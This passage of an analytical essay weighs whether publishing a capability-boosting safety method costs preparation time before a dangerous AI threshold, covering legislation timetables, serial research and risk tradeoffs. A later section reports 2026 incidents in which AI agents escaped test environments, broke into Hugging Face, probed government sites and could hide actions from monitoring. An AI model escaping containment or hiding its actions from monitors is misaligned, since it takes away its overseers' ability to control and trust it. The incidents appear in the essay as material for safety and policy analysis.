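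Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, doubt that the data can support such forecasts, because they find the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain. Much of the uncertainty is about compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on work other than final training runs. They also describe as inconclusive an attempt to measure how easily labour can replace experimental compute. If experiments are essential and compute doesn't grow, extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run them.

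Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more experiments. This reply is convincing when small experiments are informative, but less so when researchers can test a method only at the scale of the largest models.

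The amount of research people or AI systems can do at once is also limited. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some experiments must wait for the results of others, and that a million AI researchers need a way to divide the work and combine what they learn. Better coordination tools raise this limit, but developing them also takes research. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

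We can therefore no longer tell from an estimated return above one whether progress would accelerate. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents mostly duplicate work. This experiment would greatly improve forecasts of the capability gap, but it would matter less for the gap in months, which stays constant in all of Trammell's cases as long as progress depends only on the technology already available.

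### Ways past the limit

A lead could exceed its original length if nobody else would ever have found the method. The field would then keep the method's 25% extra speed until the threshold, and three years of software research would take 7.2 months less. That figure doesn't account for washing out or for software's share of progress, but it is far more than the 1.2 calendar months that the original assumptions give.

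A lasting change in how laboratories share their work could have a similar effect. In Burtsev's model, improvements that pass between laboratories can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single laboratory is. His open scenario reaches what he calls artificial superintelligence after 12.6 years, compared with 16.5 in his closed scenario, despite having 20% less research effort. The numbers are illustrative, and publishing one method wouldn't change the field this much. But a paper that persuaded laboratories to publish routinely might increase the rate of progress, and the gap in months would then grow for as long as they kept doing so.

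A fixed deadline can also break the limit, as when AI might advance before a law is in place. If investors will withdraw in January 2029 unless AI has become useful enough by then, a small head start could prevent years of delay, but only if AI would otherwise have narrowly missed the deadline.

New models also arrive in steps, which can make a small lead look much larger. If laboratories release a model every four months, software that is 1.5 months ahead has a 37.5% chance of bringing the threshold forward by one release, or four months. Otherwise the same release crosses it, so the average gain is still 1.5 months.

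### Was the present kind of AI inevitable?

The most far-reaching exception would be an early advance that sets the direction of the whole field. In its 2023 exchange with Christiano, Conjecture argued that today's approach of training ever-larger general-purpose language models was a historical accident, which it attributed to GPT-2 and GPT-3 drawing attention to scaling. Without them, it argued, researchers might have concentrated on systems that reason with explicit symbols, or on breaking problems into parts for smaller networks such as LSTMs. Conjecture accepted that general methods backed by more computation might well work best, but said science often fails to take the best path.

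Christiano expected gaps to close much faster, as in his examples of RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting. He also imagined researchers building the central technology, GPT-3, in 2010, ten years early. He estimated that AI might then have reached its 2023 level in 2018, only about five years early, and that further scaling would have been slower because people had already made the easy improvements.

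The two sides were partly discussing ideas of different scope. RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting improve language models, and many people working on those models could have found them. If the field had chosen a different approach, few people might have been working on language models. Conjecture also doubted that competition before ChatGPT had been strong enough to ensure that researchers found good ideas quickly.

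Growing compute makes it less likely that the field would have missed scaling for long. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run, so researchers who had stayed with LSTMs would have had more and more to gain from switching. But companies design chips and software for the methods they already use, and students learn those methods, so a late rival would have had much less support. These pressures could preserve a poor choice for years, though probably not indefinitely if a much better one was available.

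The safety team's method improves the current approach, so this exception probably doesn't apply to it. If an advance did change the field's direction, a single number of months would be a poor measure of its effect. The two histories might reach the same level of capability with very different kinds of AI, and a threshold defined for one might mean little in the other.

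## Sorting processes into those that speed up with AI and those that keep to the calendar

Reaching the threshold earlier leaves the world less prepared only if safety research, lawmaking and other preparations don't also finish earlier. The team's method brings the threshold forward by five days, but if every preparation also finished five days sooner, the world would be just as ready.

*Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is an 80,000 Hours podcast interview in which Rob Wiblin asked whether people should be happy in the extreme case where all AI work, on safety and capabilities alike, went 20% faster. Christiano thought it wouldn't matter much for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and that everything would mostly just happen sooner. He thought the main benefit would go to people and animals living in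 the next hundred years, and he considered the change roughly neutral for the long term.

He reasoned earlier in the conversation that if people did one more unit of every kind of AI work, everything would come forward by one unit, so the average piece of AI work doesn't change where AI development leads. He also mentioned some effects that he called second-order and very hard to reason about. The amount of computing hardware available when powerful AI arrives might differ, as might the amount of political change that has happened by then.

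Those exceptions matter here because hardware and politics are among the things that might not go 20% faster. Suppose the threshold is 36 months away and a safety method needs 30 months of research. With everything 20% faster, the threshold arrives after 30 months and the method after 25, so the method is still ready first and its margin shrinks only from six months to five. But a law that needs 33 months of drafting and bargaining, which AI doesn't shorten, would take effect three months after the threshold instead of three months before it.

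Many processes have a part that speeds up and a part that doesn't. Call the fixed part b months, and suppose the whole process would have finished s months before the threshold. Apart from the work that speeds up, it had b + s months available. Now it has (b + s)/1.2 months and still needs b, so it finishes too late if

**s < 0.2 × b**

A regulation that needs 12 months of AI research followed by 21 months of consultation would have been three months early. A fifth of the 21 months is 4.2 months, which is more than the three-month margin, so the regulation now arrives about a month late.

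The calculation is simpler when progress shifts once instead of speeding up. If the threshold moves D months earlier and the preparation finishes m months earlier, the preparation loses D − m months. An *AI-paced process* speeds up or starts earlier when AI advances faster, so m can be as large as D, in which case the preparation loses no time. A *calendar-bound process* keeps the same duration or date however fast AI advances, so m is zero and the preparation loses all D months.

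### What each process is waiting for

Processes can be sorted by what would have to happen for them to finish sooner. A process may be waiting for a fixed date, for people to read, argue or learn, for something physical such as a cell culture to grow, or for a more capable model. Only the last kind automatically happens earlier when AI advances earlier. The table applies this test to a threshold that arrives three months early. Its last column gives rough judgments, not measurements.

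| Process | What it mainly waits for | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and terms of office | A date | 3 |
| Legislation | People's time, and dates when lawmakers meet | Nearly 3 |
| Treaty talks | People's time | Nearly 3 |
| Technical standards | People's time | Nearly 3 |
| Court cases | People's time and hearing dates | Nearly 3 |
| Training of specialists | People's time | Nearly 3 |
| Public understanding | People's time, and AI they can see for themselves | Between 0 and 3 |
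| Clinical trials and laboratory biology | Physical time | Nearly 3 |
| Evaluations of new models | A more capable model | About 0 |
| Safety experiments that need such models | A more capable model | About 0 |
| Work that AI can do itself | A more capable model | About 0 |

A process often has several steps, and speeding up one helps only if the others don't hold the process back. AI can help a lawyer write a brief in an afternoon, but the other side still gets its time to reply and the judge still has other cases. If faster drafting leads people to bring more cases, the queue may get longer. AI might also pick better drug candidates, so fewer trials fail, but a trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years.

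MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that American regulators held a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. This may be partly because the Food and Drug Administration must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Even instant analysis of the trial data wouldn't have shortened that notice period. However, officials can sometimes start a waiting period before the preceding work is finished, for instance by announcing a meeting while they are still expecting the data. A fixed waiting period therefore doesn't always delay the result by its full length.

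Safety research includes both kinds of process. In the 2019 interview, Christiano divided alignment work into conceptual thinking about which approaches could work for very powerful systems, experiments on human reasoning, and putting the ideas into practice with machine learning. His team had spent much of the previous year preparing for the machine learning work, partly by scaling up language models until the behaviour they wanted to study would start to appear. Such work starts earlier if better models arrive earlier. Experiments on whether people can judge a debate between two AI systems also need participants' time. Conceptual work was mostly limited by how long people took to think, and adding people doesn't shorten it much where each step depends on the last.

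AI may now take over some of that thinking. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI in their safety work as it improves. But she added that checking everything the AI produces would slow the work down, and that people who don't check it may give the AI the power to take over. So even if AI does the safety work by itself, the checking may still run at human speed.

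People also do part of the work in evaluations. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about eleven weeks. If every model arrives three months early, the evaluators start and finish three months early and have as much time as before. But if the gaps between models also shrink, the next model may arrive before the evaluators have finished with the last.

### Laws that follow incidents

Some laws are hard to sort because lawmakers pass them only after something has gone wrong. Christiano expected AI developers to agree on restraint more easily if they had seen clear near misses, and more researchers to take an interest in alignment problems as those problems became obvious. If the incident that persuades people requires a certain AI capability, it happens sooner when that capability arrives sooner, and the law can follow sooner.

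Whether the law still arrives in time depends on whether AI progress moves earlier by a fixed amount or speeds up. Suppose the incident would happen ten months before the threshold and lawmakers need nine months to respond. If all levels of AI come three months early, the incident and the threshold both move by three months, so the gap is still ten months and the law arrives a month before the threshold. If progress is 20% faster instead, the gap shrinks to a little over eight months and the law arrives after the threshold.

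Reaching the capability threshold earlier can't change the date of an incident that has already happened. Once lawmakers have started responding to it, the rest of the process keeps to the calendar, so an earlier threshold leaves them less time to finish beforehand. The more warnings have already occurred when the safety team publishes, the less the team can count on new laws arriving earlier along with the threshold.

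Fixed legislative sessions make the effect uneven. Suppose a legislature takes up new bills only from January to May, and an incident happens three months early. If it moves from September to June, lawmakers still start work the following January. If it moves from June to March, they can start in March instead of the following January, ten months earlier. Averaged over all the times of year when the incident might happen, they start three months earlier, just as they would without fixed sessions. This average holds because sessions recur. A date that occurs only once, such as the start of a particular legal duty, does not move.

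There may also be no single incident that persuades people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if each advance is modest, people may struggle to agree that anything serious is happening. Lawmakers would then depend on a slower change in public understanding, which would come partly from better AI and partly from people having had time to get used to it.

### From January 2028 to October 2027

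If a threshold moves from 15 January 2028 to 15 October 2027, the only legal duties that drop out are those that start between the two dates, because they are not yet in force when the threshold is reached. Different parts of the EU's AI Act start to apply on different dates, and lawmakers changed some of these in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out most of the current dates, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists when the newest prohibitions start.

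| EU duty | Start | In force on 15 October 2027? | In force on 15 January 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Newly added prohibitions | 2 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 | No | Yes |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | No | No |

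Only the duties for high-risk uses would not yet apply if AI reached the threshold on the earlier date. They would start seven weeks after that date and about six weeks before the original one. New York's RAISE Act, which places safety duties on developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and would be in force on both dates. A state audit requirement that started on 1 January 2028 would not yet apply on the earlier date, although it would have been in force for only two weeks by the original one.

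In this example, the loss of the EU duties would matter little to someone worried about AI that speeds up its own development, though more to someone worried about very capable AI in policing. The duties cover the use of AI in areas such as hiring, insurance, education and border control, and Legal 500's list of these areas doesn't include automating AI research. The duties on general-purpose models are closer to the team's concern, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers who break them.

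A gap of a few weeks can also have effects that outlast it. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on an October 2027 model and sells it in November, before the duties start. The tool is exempt until the company significantly redesigns it. If the model arrives in January instead, the duties apply to the tool from its first day. Companies that update their tools often would lose this exemption quickly, but others might keep it for years.

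Lawmakers can change the dates, but doing so takes time. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later. The new law postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. That is a good reason to treat standards as calendar-bound, and it shows that an official starting date can be too optimistic. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

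Elections would make no difference in this example. The winner of the November 2028 US presidential election takes office in January 2029, so the same president is in office on both threshold dates. A three-month shift has about a 6% chance of crossing a handover that happens every four years. For the team's five-day shift, the chance is about one in 300. The five-day shift would move the threshold ahead of the start of the EU's high-risk duties only if the threshold would otherwise have fallen within five days after 2 December 2027. A small shift will most likely cross no important date, but if it does cross one, the loss can be much larger than five days' worth.

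### Can institutions speed up too?

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Christiano that if every historical process accelerated equally, the same events would simply happen sooner, but they argue that institutions won't keep up with research. They imagine the scientific and technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

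MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people will struggle to make good decisions when technology moves ten times as fast and human thinking doesn't speed up, though they don't claim that faster progress is worse overall. At that pace, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, leaders serve for years at a time, and officials need background knowledge that they may be unable to acquire once events are moving quickly.

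This argument is much stronger for a tenfold acceleration than for a 20% one. During a three-year treaty negotiation, a tenfold acceleration would produce thirty years of technological progress at the old pace, while a 20% acceleration would produce about 3.6 years. Governments already deal with changes in pace as small as 20%. Before the threshold, the more likely problem is that a particular law or treaty will be finished slightly too late to be in place when the threshold is reached.

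AI can also speed up deliberation and administration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes many ways this could happen. AI could check arguments, forecast the effects of policies and help draft regulations. AI negotiators could find deals that people would miss, and might examine each side's secrets, report only the agreed terms and delete the rest. If these tools work, the pace of some treaty talks and standards-setting would depend partly on AI.

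The evidence for this reply is thin so far. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. This suggests that AI can help people reconsider their beliefs, which is an important part of deliberation. But the experiment measured changes in individual beliefs, not whether a committee would reach agreement sooner. Committee members often disagree because their interests conflict, and better information may not change that.

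The EU's amendment is a rough check on the reply. Capable language models were widely available during the eight months it took and while the standards committees were falling behind, yet AI didn't make either process fast. AI may still have helped, since nobody knows how long these processes would have taken without it, and later models may help more. Most firms in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite also hadn't seen AI raise their productivity.

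Governments also limit their own use of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that civil servants in sensitive areas of the American and British governments couldn't easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Politicians may distrust AI advice, or ignore it when they dislike it, much as they often choose human advisers for loyalty. Governments could remove some of these obstacles now by changing procurement rules and training staff. Until they do, it is safer to assume that faster AI barely shortens their work, and to check how the estimate changes if AI shortens it by, say, a quarter.

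MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an earlier start could even help institutions. Early software progress leaves fewer quick gains for after the threshold, so people might have more time to react during the fastest stage. In that case, governments would lose time before the threshold but gain some after it. The added time would help only with decisions that can wait until after the threshold, which excludes a treaty that countries will sign only while none of them knows who will be ahead.

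Lawmakers could also tie rules to AI progress instead of dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. A duty tied to that trigger would start three months early if AI reached it three months early. People would still have to finish negotiating the rule beforehand, and someone would have to measure how much labour AI had automated.

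## Pricing the months lost to safety research and governance

Because of the team's paper, calendar-bound work has five fewer days before the threshold. The value of those days depends on when they fall, because a day of safety research just before the threshold may achieve far more than a day now.

An early advance also changes how much time people have with AI at each level of capability. When the software shift is complete, AI as a whole is 18 days ahead, so people have lost 18 days with AI at roughly its present level. By the threshold three years later, the lead has shrunk to five days, so people have gained 13 days with the more capable systems that come in between.

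### Early months and late months

In the 2023 exchange with Conjecture, Christiano argued that later days are worth more than earlier ones. He expected investment in safety and other kinds of adaptation to increase greatly as the risks became more immediate. He also thought research would become much more useful, and guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. In his example, a world that loses a year now and gets half a year back later breaks even if later years are worth twice as much.

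The general rule takes one more step. Suppose an advance puts AI L months ahead now and brings the threshold forward by wL months. The remaining (1 − w)L months come back later, so the net cost is

**L × (value of an early month) − (1 − w)L × (value of a late month)**

This is zero when

**value of a late month / value of an early month = 1/(1 − w)**

If w is 0.5, late days must be worth twice as much as early ones, which is Christiano's factor. The team's pass-through from software to the threshold is just under 0.12, which gives a ratio of about 1.13. But that counts the early loss as the full 1.5 months by which software is ahead. Safety researchers mostly study whole AI systems, which are only 18 days ahead at first. Five of those 18 days remain at the threshold, so the ratio becomes about 1.4.

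The 13 days also come back gradually, with more returning in the first year than in the third, because the lead halves every twenty months. If the value of a day doubles smoothly over the three years, the returned days are worth on average 1.34 times as much as a day today, slightly too little to break even.

A more serious complication is that the effect of an early advance depends on why late days are worth more. If they are worth more because AI is more capable by then, the advance adds days of the valuable kind. If they are worth more because the safety field hires more people every year on a fixed schedule, the advance adds no such days and cuts off the last five, when the field is largest. The table shows the effect of publishing, measured in days of today's safety research.

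| Value of a day at the threshold, compared with today | If value rises with AI's capability | If value rises with the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 days lost | 5 days lost |
| Twice as much | 1 day lost | 10 days lost |
| Ten times as much | 22 days gained | About 50 days lost |

Christiano's reasons mostly belong in the middle column, since he expected people to respond to visible risks. One commenter doubted that they would respond well, because greater awareness of AI risk had sometimes led people to push capabilities harder. The tenfold figure is only Christiano's impression, and whether the answer is positive or negative depends on it.

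Christiano thought faster AI progress had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, while Conjecture put the change at GPT-2. But he thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind about whether faster progress was harmful in 2023, if really good safety work turned out to begin only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes that view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His company was scaling up its models throughout that period, so the conclusion is convenient for him, but his point about what researchers could study is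 reasonable.

### Research that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion by separating *serial research*, whose steps must be done in order, from work that many people can do at once. In his toy model, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

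In this model, the serial work takes 25 years, so the field has barely enough time to finish if advanced AI is 26 years away. Soares called bringing AI two years closer a "death sentence", even if the world got all 900 person-years of the parallel work in return, because only 24 years would remain for the serial work.

The length of the longest serial piece matters more than serial work's share of the total, which is 10% here. With only one 25-year piece, serial work would be 2.5% of the total and the field would still fail. If the longest piece takes 20 years, the field has four years to spare even after losing two. If it takes 30, the field fails with or without the loss. If none of the work is serial, finishing 1,000 person-years in 24 years instead of 26 takes about 42 people instead of 39.

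Research that needs 25 years will miss a threshold three years away, with or without the team's five days. The five days matter only if the research would otherwise have finished in the last five days before the threshold. If the time it needs is equally likely to be anything up to ten years, the chance of that is about one in 730. This is small, but not negligible to someone who believes that failure means human extinction.

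Christiano's argument doesn't hold for this kind of research, because a serial project that has already started needs calendar time, and it now has five fewer days. How much this matters depends on how serial research combines with the other kind. If their values add, and the other kind becomes ten times as valuable as AI improves, publishing remains a gain unless serial work accounts for more than about four fifths of the value of safety research today. If success requires both kinds, no amount of the other kind can make up for an unfinished serial project.

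One reply to Soares is that little of today's safety research looks like this. A reader pointed out that his examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up when more people join, as it does in wartime. Another participant answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Soares thought many people could observe the behaviour of current models in parallel, but new theory might have to wait for a new generation of researchers. He doubted that a field needing three such generations in sequence could get through them in five years.

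*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* also asks, about Anthropic's plans, whether safety requires 10 to 30 years of research that can't be done in parallel. Nobody has a good way to measure this. AI companies assign large groups of engineers to safety work, which makes sense only if many people can share it, but the companies may just be doing the part that is easy to share.

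The other reply is that some research can't begin until capable models exist. Soares imagined a capabilities researcher who argues this and promises to stop just before the work becomes dangerous. He answered that little time would be left by then, because several groups would make the same discoveries, the crucial ideas would probably be public, and someone would continue.

Suppose a serial project needs a model that would otherwise arrive in a year. If the team's method brings the model forward by 12 days and the threshold by five, the project gains a week to work before the threshold. A theoretical project that could start today loses five days, because the threshold arrives sooner and the project didn't need to wait for the model.

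### An extra month for the whole field

Someone who delays dangerous AI by a month gives every safety researcher an extra month to work. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used this reasoning to argue that 40% to 60% of alignment researchers should work on "buying time", when they thought only about 20% did. They guessed that the best researchers are at least 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher might do more good by giving the best ones an extra month than by doing research.

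Larsen and colleagues placed the most value on time gained when a dangerous system is nearly finished. If a safety test reveals misbehaviour in such a system and the company holds it back, researchers can use advanced AI assistants during the delay, and they know how the dangerous system works. Larsen and colleagues guessed that a year of research with these assistants might be worth five to ten times as much as a year without them. In their view, slowing progress by publishing less provides neither advantage, although it still gives a larger and better-informed field more time. If the safety team withheld its method, it would gain this less valuable kind of time.

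A critic of these numbers estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on AI capabilities, so an average person would have to be 100 times better at delaying AI than at safety research to justify switching. Another commenter replied that the number of capabilities researchers cancels out. An average alignment researcher does a three-hundredth of the field's work in a year, so one who spends the year delaying AI instead only has to delay it by a three-hundredth of a year, or about 29 hours, to break even.

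The 29-hour figure is correct, but how hard it is to save that time depends on how many people work on AI. If 30,000 people contribute equally, one person's work for a year advances AI by about 18 minutes, so saving 29 hours means removing a year's work by 100 people. Few researchers could do that by persuading individuals, but a company policy or a law easily could. The multiplier therefore gives people who can influence such decisions a strong reason to try, but it is a weak argument for moving half the field.

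Delay can also let less safety-conscious developers catch up. Larsen and colleagues guessed that the leading laboratories were more than six months ahead of these competitors, and Larsen considered the risk of losing that lead the strongest argument against buying time.

The same multiplication applies to the team's paper. Losing five days each adds up to about four person-years of work for 300 safety researchers, and about 41 for 3,000. But publishing also gives all of them the method six months early. If it makes their work just under 3% more productive during those six months, they recover the five days, whatever the size of the field. If days at the end are worth ten times as much because of when they fall, the required gain rises to about 27%. A training method might well save that much time in experiments, but it probably wouldn't help much with theory.

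### What companies did with the delays of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its work twice in 2026. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each type of work before letting it restart. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and expand monitoring. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

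The safeguards may cause more delay than the pause did. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. At the growth rates assumed for the team, a 20% loss of compute across all training would put a company about 25 days behind. The actual delay is shorter because the safeguards affect only some parts of training.

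The second pause came in late September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. It resumed on 1 October, about a week later. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its most capable models with no internet access.

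That week supports the claim that late time is valuable, since weaker models probably couldn't have found so many flaws so quickly. It is much weaker evidence that a week is enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs.

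Anthropic announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks, on 30 November. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic was also revising its training environments and data to improve alignment, and restricting its most sensitive models to tightly controlled computing clusters. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not progressed enough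 by January.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Its author still believes there was a real delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

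It is harder to tell how much time the delay gives the field, because Anthropic's smaller research projects and its competitors' work continue. The delay would push the threshold back by the full six weeks only if the postponed model, or one that depends on it, would otherwise have got there first and nothing else made up the time. The number of vulnerabilities fixed also doesn't show how much safer the next model will be, or whether Anthropic would have fixed them anyway.

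### Asking for a year or two

All these delays lasted weeks. In a December 2022 discussion, Christiano guessed that concern about AI would produce three to six months of delay if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his median scenario for a bad outcome. Amodei now wants an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. He argued in his September essay that this could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies used the time to advance alignment. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities as better day-to-day operations, alignment, ways to see what happens inside models, and testing.

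In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If nine successive models each caused a full delay of 60 to 90 days, the total would be between one and a half and just over two years, close to what he asked for. Nine 14-day delays would total four months. Both totals are upper limits, because companies could continue their research with older models while they waited.

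A year or two may not be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful development can make the risks very small. If Amodei is right, the extra time would let companies do work they already know how to do. If Soares is right about serial research, the same two years would be very valuable if the field is nearly finished, but useless if it needs twenty. OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits on 30 November, but theirs were on how much smarter than people AI should become, and such limits could last much longer than two years.

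### Why governance gains come in steps

A researcher who loses five days usually loses about five days' worth of results, but lawmakers who lose the same time may lose nothing or an entire law, as with the EU's high-risk duties. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Slowness is only part of the difficulty, because a bill with half the votes it needs may achieve nothing.

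For Amodei's waiting period to take effect, Congress would have to pass a bill, and an agency would have to hire experts, decide which models count as much more capable, and begin enforcement. His related proposal to block models that cross certain capability thresholds would also leave an agency to set the thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he suggests no values. Suppose all this takes 24 months.

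| When AI would reach the threshold | Two weeks earlier | Two months earlier | Five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 20 | No law either way | No law either way | Law gained |
| Month 25 | Law still in time | Law lost | Law in time either way |
| Month 36 | Law still in time | Law still in time | Law in time either way |

Someone who doesn't know the timetable has to multiply the value of the law by the chance that the shift makes it late. If the law is equally likely to be ready at any time from a year before the threshold to a year after it, that chance is 0.7% for a five-day shift and about 12.5% for a three-month shift. The expected loss still rises in proportion to the number of days. A funder with a hundred grants can reasonably use that average, but an official working on one bill should use the actual timetable.

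Real steps are less sharp than the ones in the table. Companies need time to comply, so a law that takes effect the day before the threshold achieves little. An unfinished bill has some value, because lawmakers can pass it quickly after an incident. Voluntary measures can start sooner than laws. Anthropic began working with outside evaluators inside the company within months of promising to. However, thezvi reports that AI companies haven't given such evaluators the full employee-like access they were promised.

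Extra time does little for governance if the government wouldn't use it. In September President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". If that remained federal policy until he left office in January 2029, reaching a capability threshold in March 2028 instead of June 2028 would not prevent any federal law to slow AI down. Delaying the threshold from June 2028 to June 2029 would give his successor about five months to act.

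## Working out whether an earlier arrival raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe

Losing five days of preparation makes crossing the threshold more dangerous. But if powerful AI would protect people from other dangers, getting it five days sooner also shortens their exposure to those dangers. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes these two kinds of risk. A *state risk*, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. A *transition risk*, which the book calls a "step risk", comes from going through a change and ends when the change is complete. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

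Bostrom imagines a lever that speeds up the large-scale development of civilisation while daily life goes on at its usual pace. If civilisation is heading for a safer condition, pulling the lever lowers state risk, because civilisation gets there sooner. Pulling it has no direct effect on transition risk, but it leaves people less time to prepare for the transition.

Suppose that each year brings a 0.1% chance of some catastrophe that safe, powerful AI would prevent from then on. Suppose also that the threshold carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that another year of preparation would reduce this by one percentage point. These figures are only illustrations. If the threshold comes five days early, the changes are

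**state risk avoided: 0.1% × 5/365 = about 1 in 73,000**

**transition risk added: 1% × 5/365 = about 1 in 7,300**

If all the preparation also finishes five days sooner, the second line is zero and the early arrival slightly lowers the total risk. If none of it does, the team's paper adds about 1 in 8,100 to that risk. The two lines cancel if a tenth of the preparation is tied to calendar dates and so doesn't finish sooner.

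### If the end comes earlier too

Ord also uses his curve of how well humanity is doing, v(t), to value an earlier arrival of everything. The value of the future is the area under the curve from now until humanity ends at time τ. He moves the whole curve earlier by a short time δt and divides the area into pieces. A is the first slice, of width δt, B is everything from there to τ, and C is a slice of the same width just after τ.

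Without the advance, humanity gets A + B. With it, humanity skips A. If the end date is fixed, as it would be for an asteroid on its way to Earth, people get B + C. But if the end also comes δt earlier, as it would if some invention were bound to destroy everyone soon after its discovery, they get only B. A is worth about v₀δt and C about v_τδt, where v₀ is the value per unit of time now and v_τ is the value at the end. The advance therefore changes the value of the future by

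**(v_τ − v₀)δt if the end date is fixed**

**−v₀δt if the end date moves too**

Suppose life just before humanity's end is ten times as good as life today. If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by five days gains the equivalent of 45 days at today's level. If the end date also comes five days earlier, the advance loses five days at today's level. Ord points out in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that, with this tenfold difference, a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough for the advance to break even.

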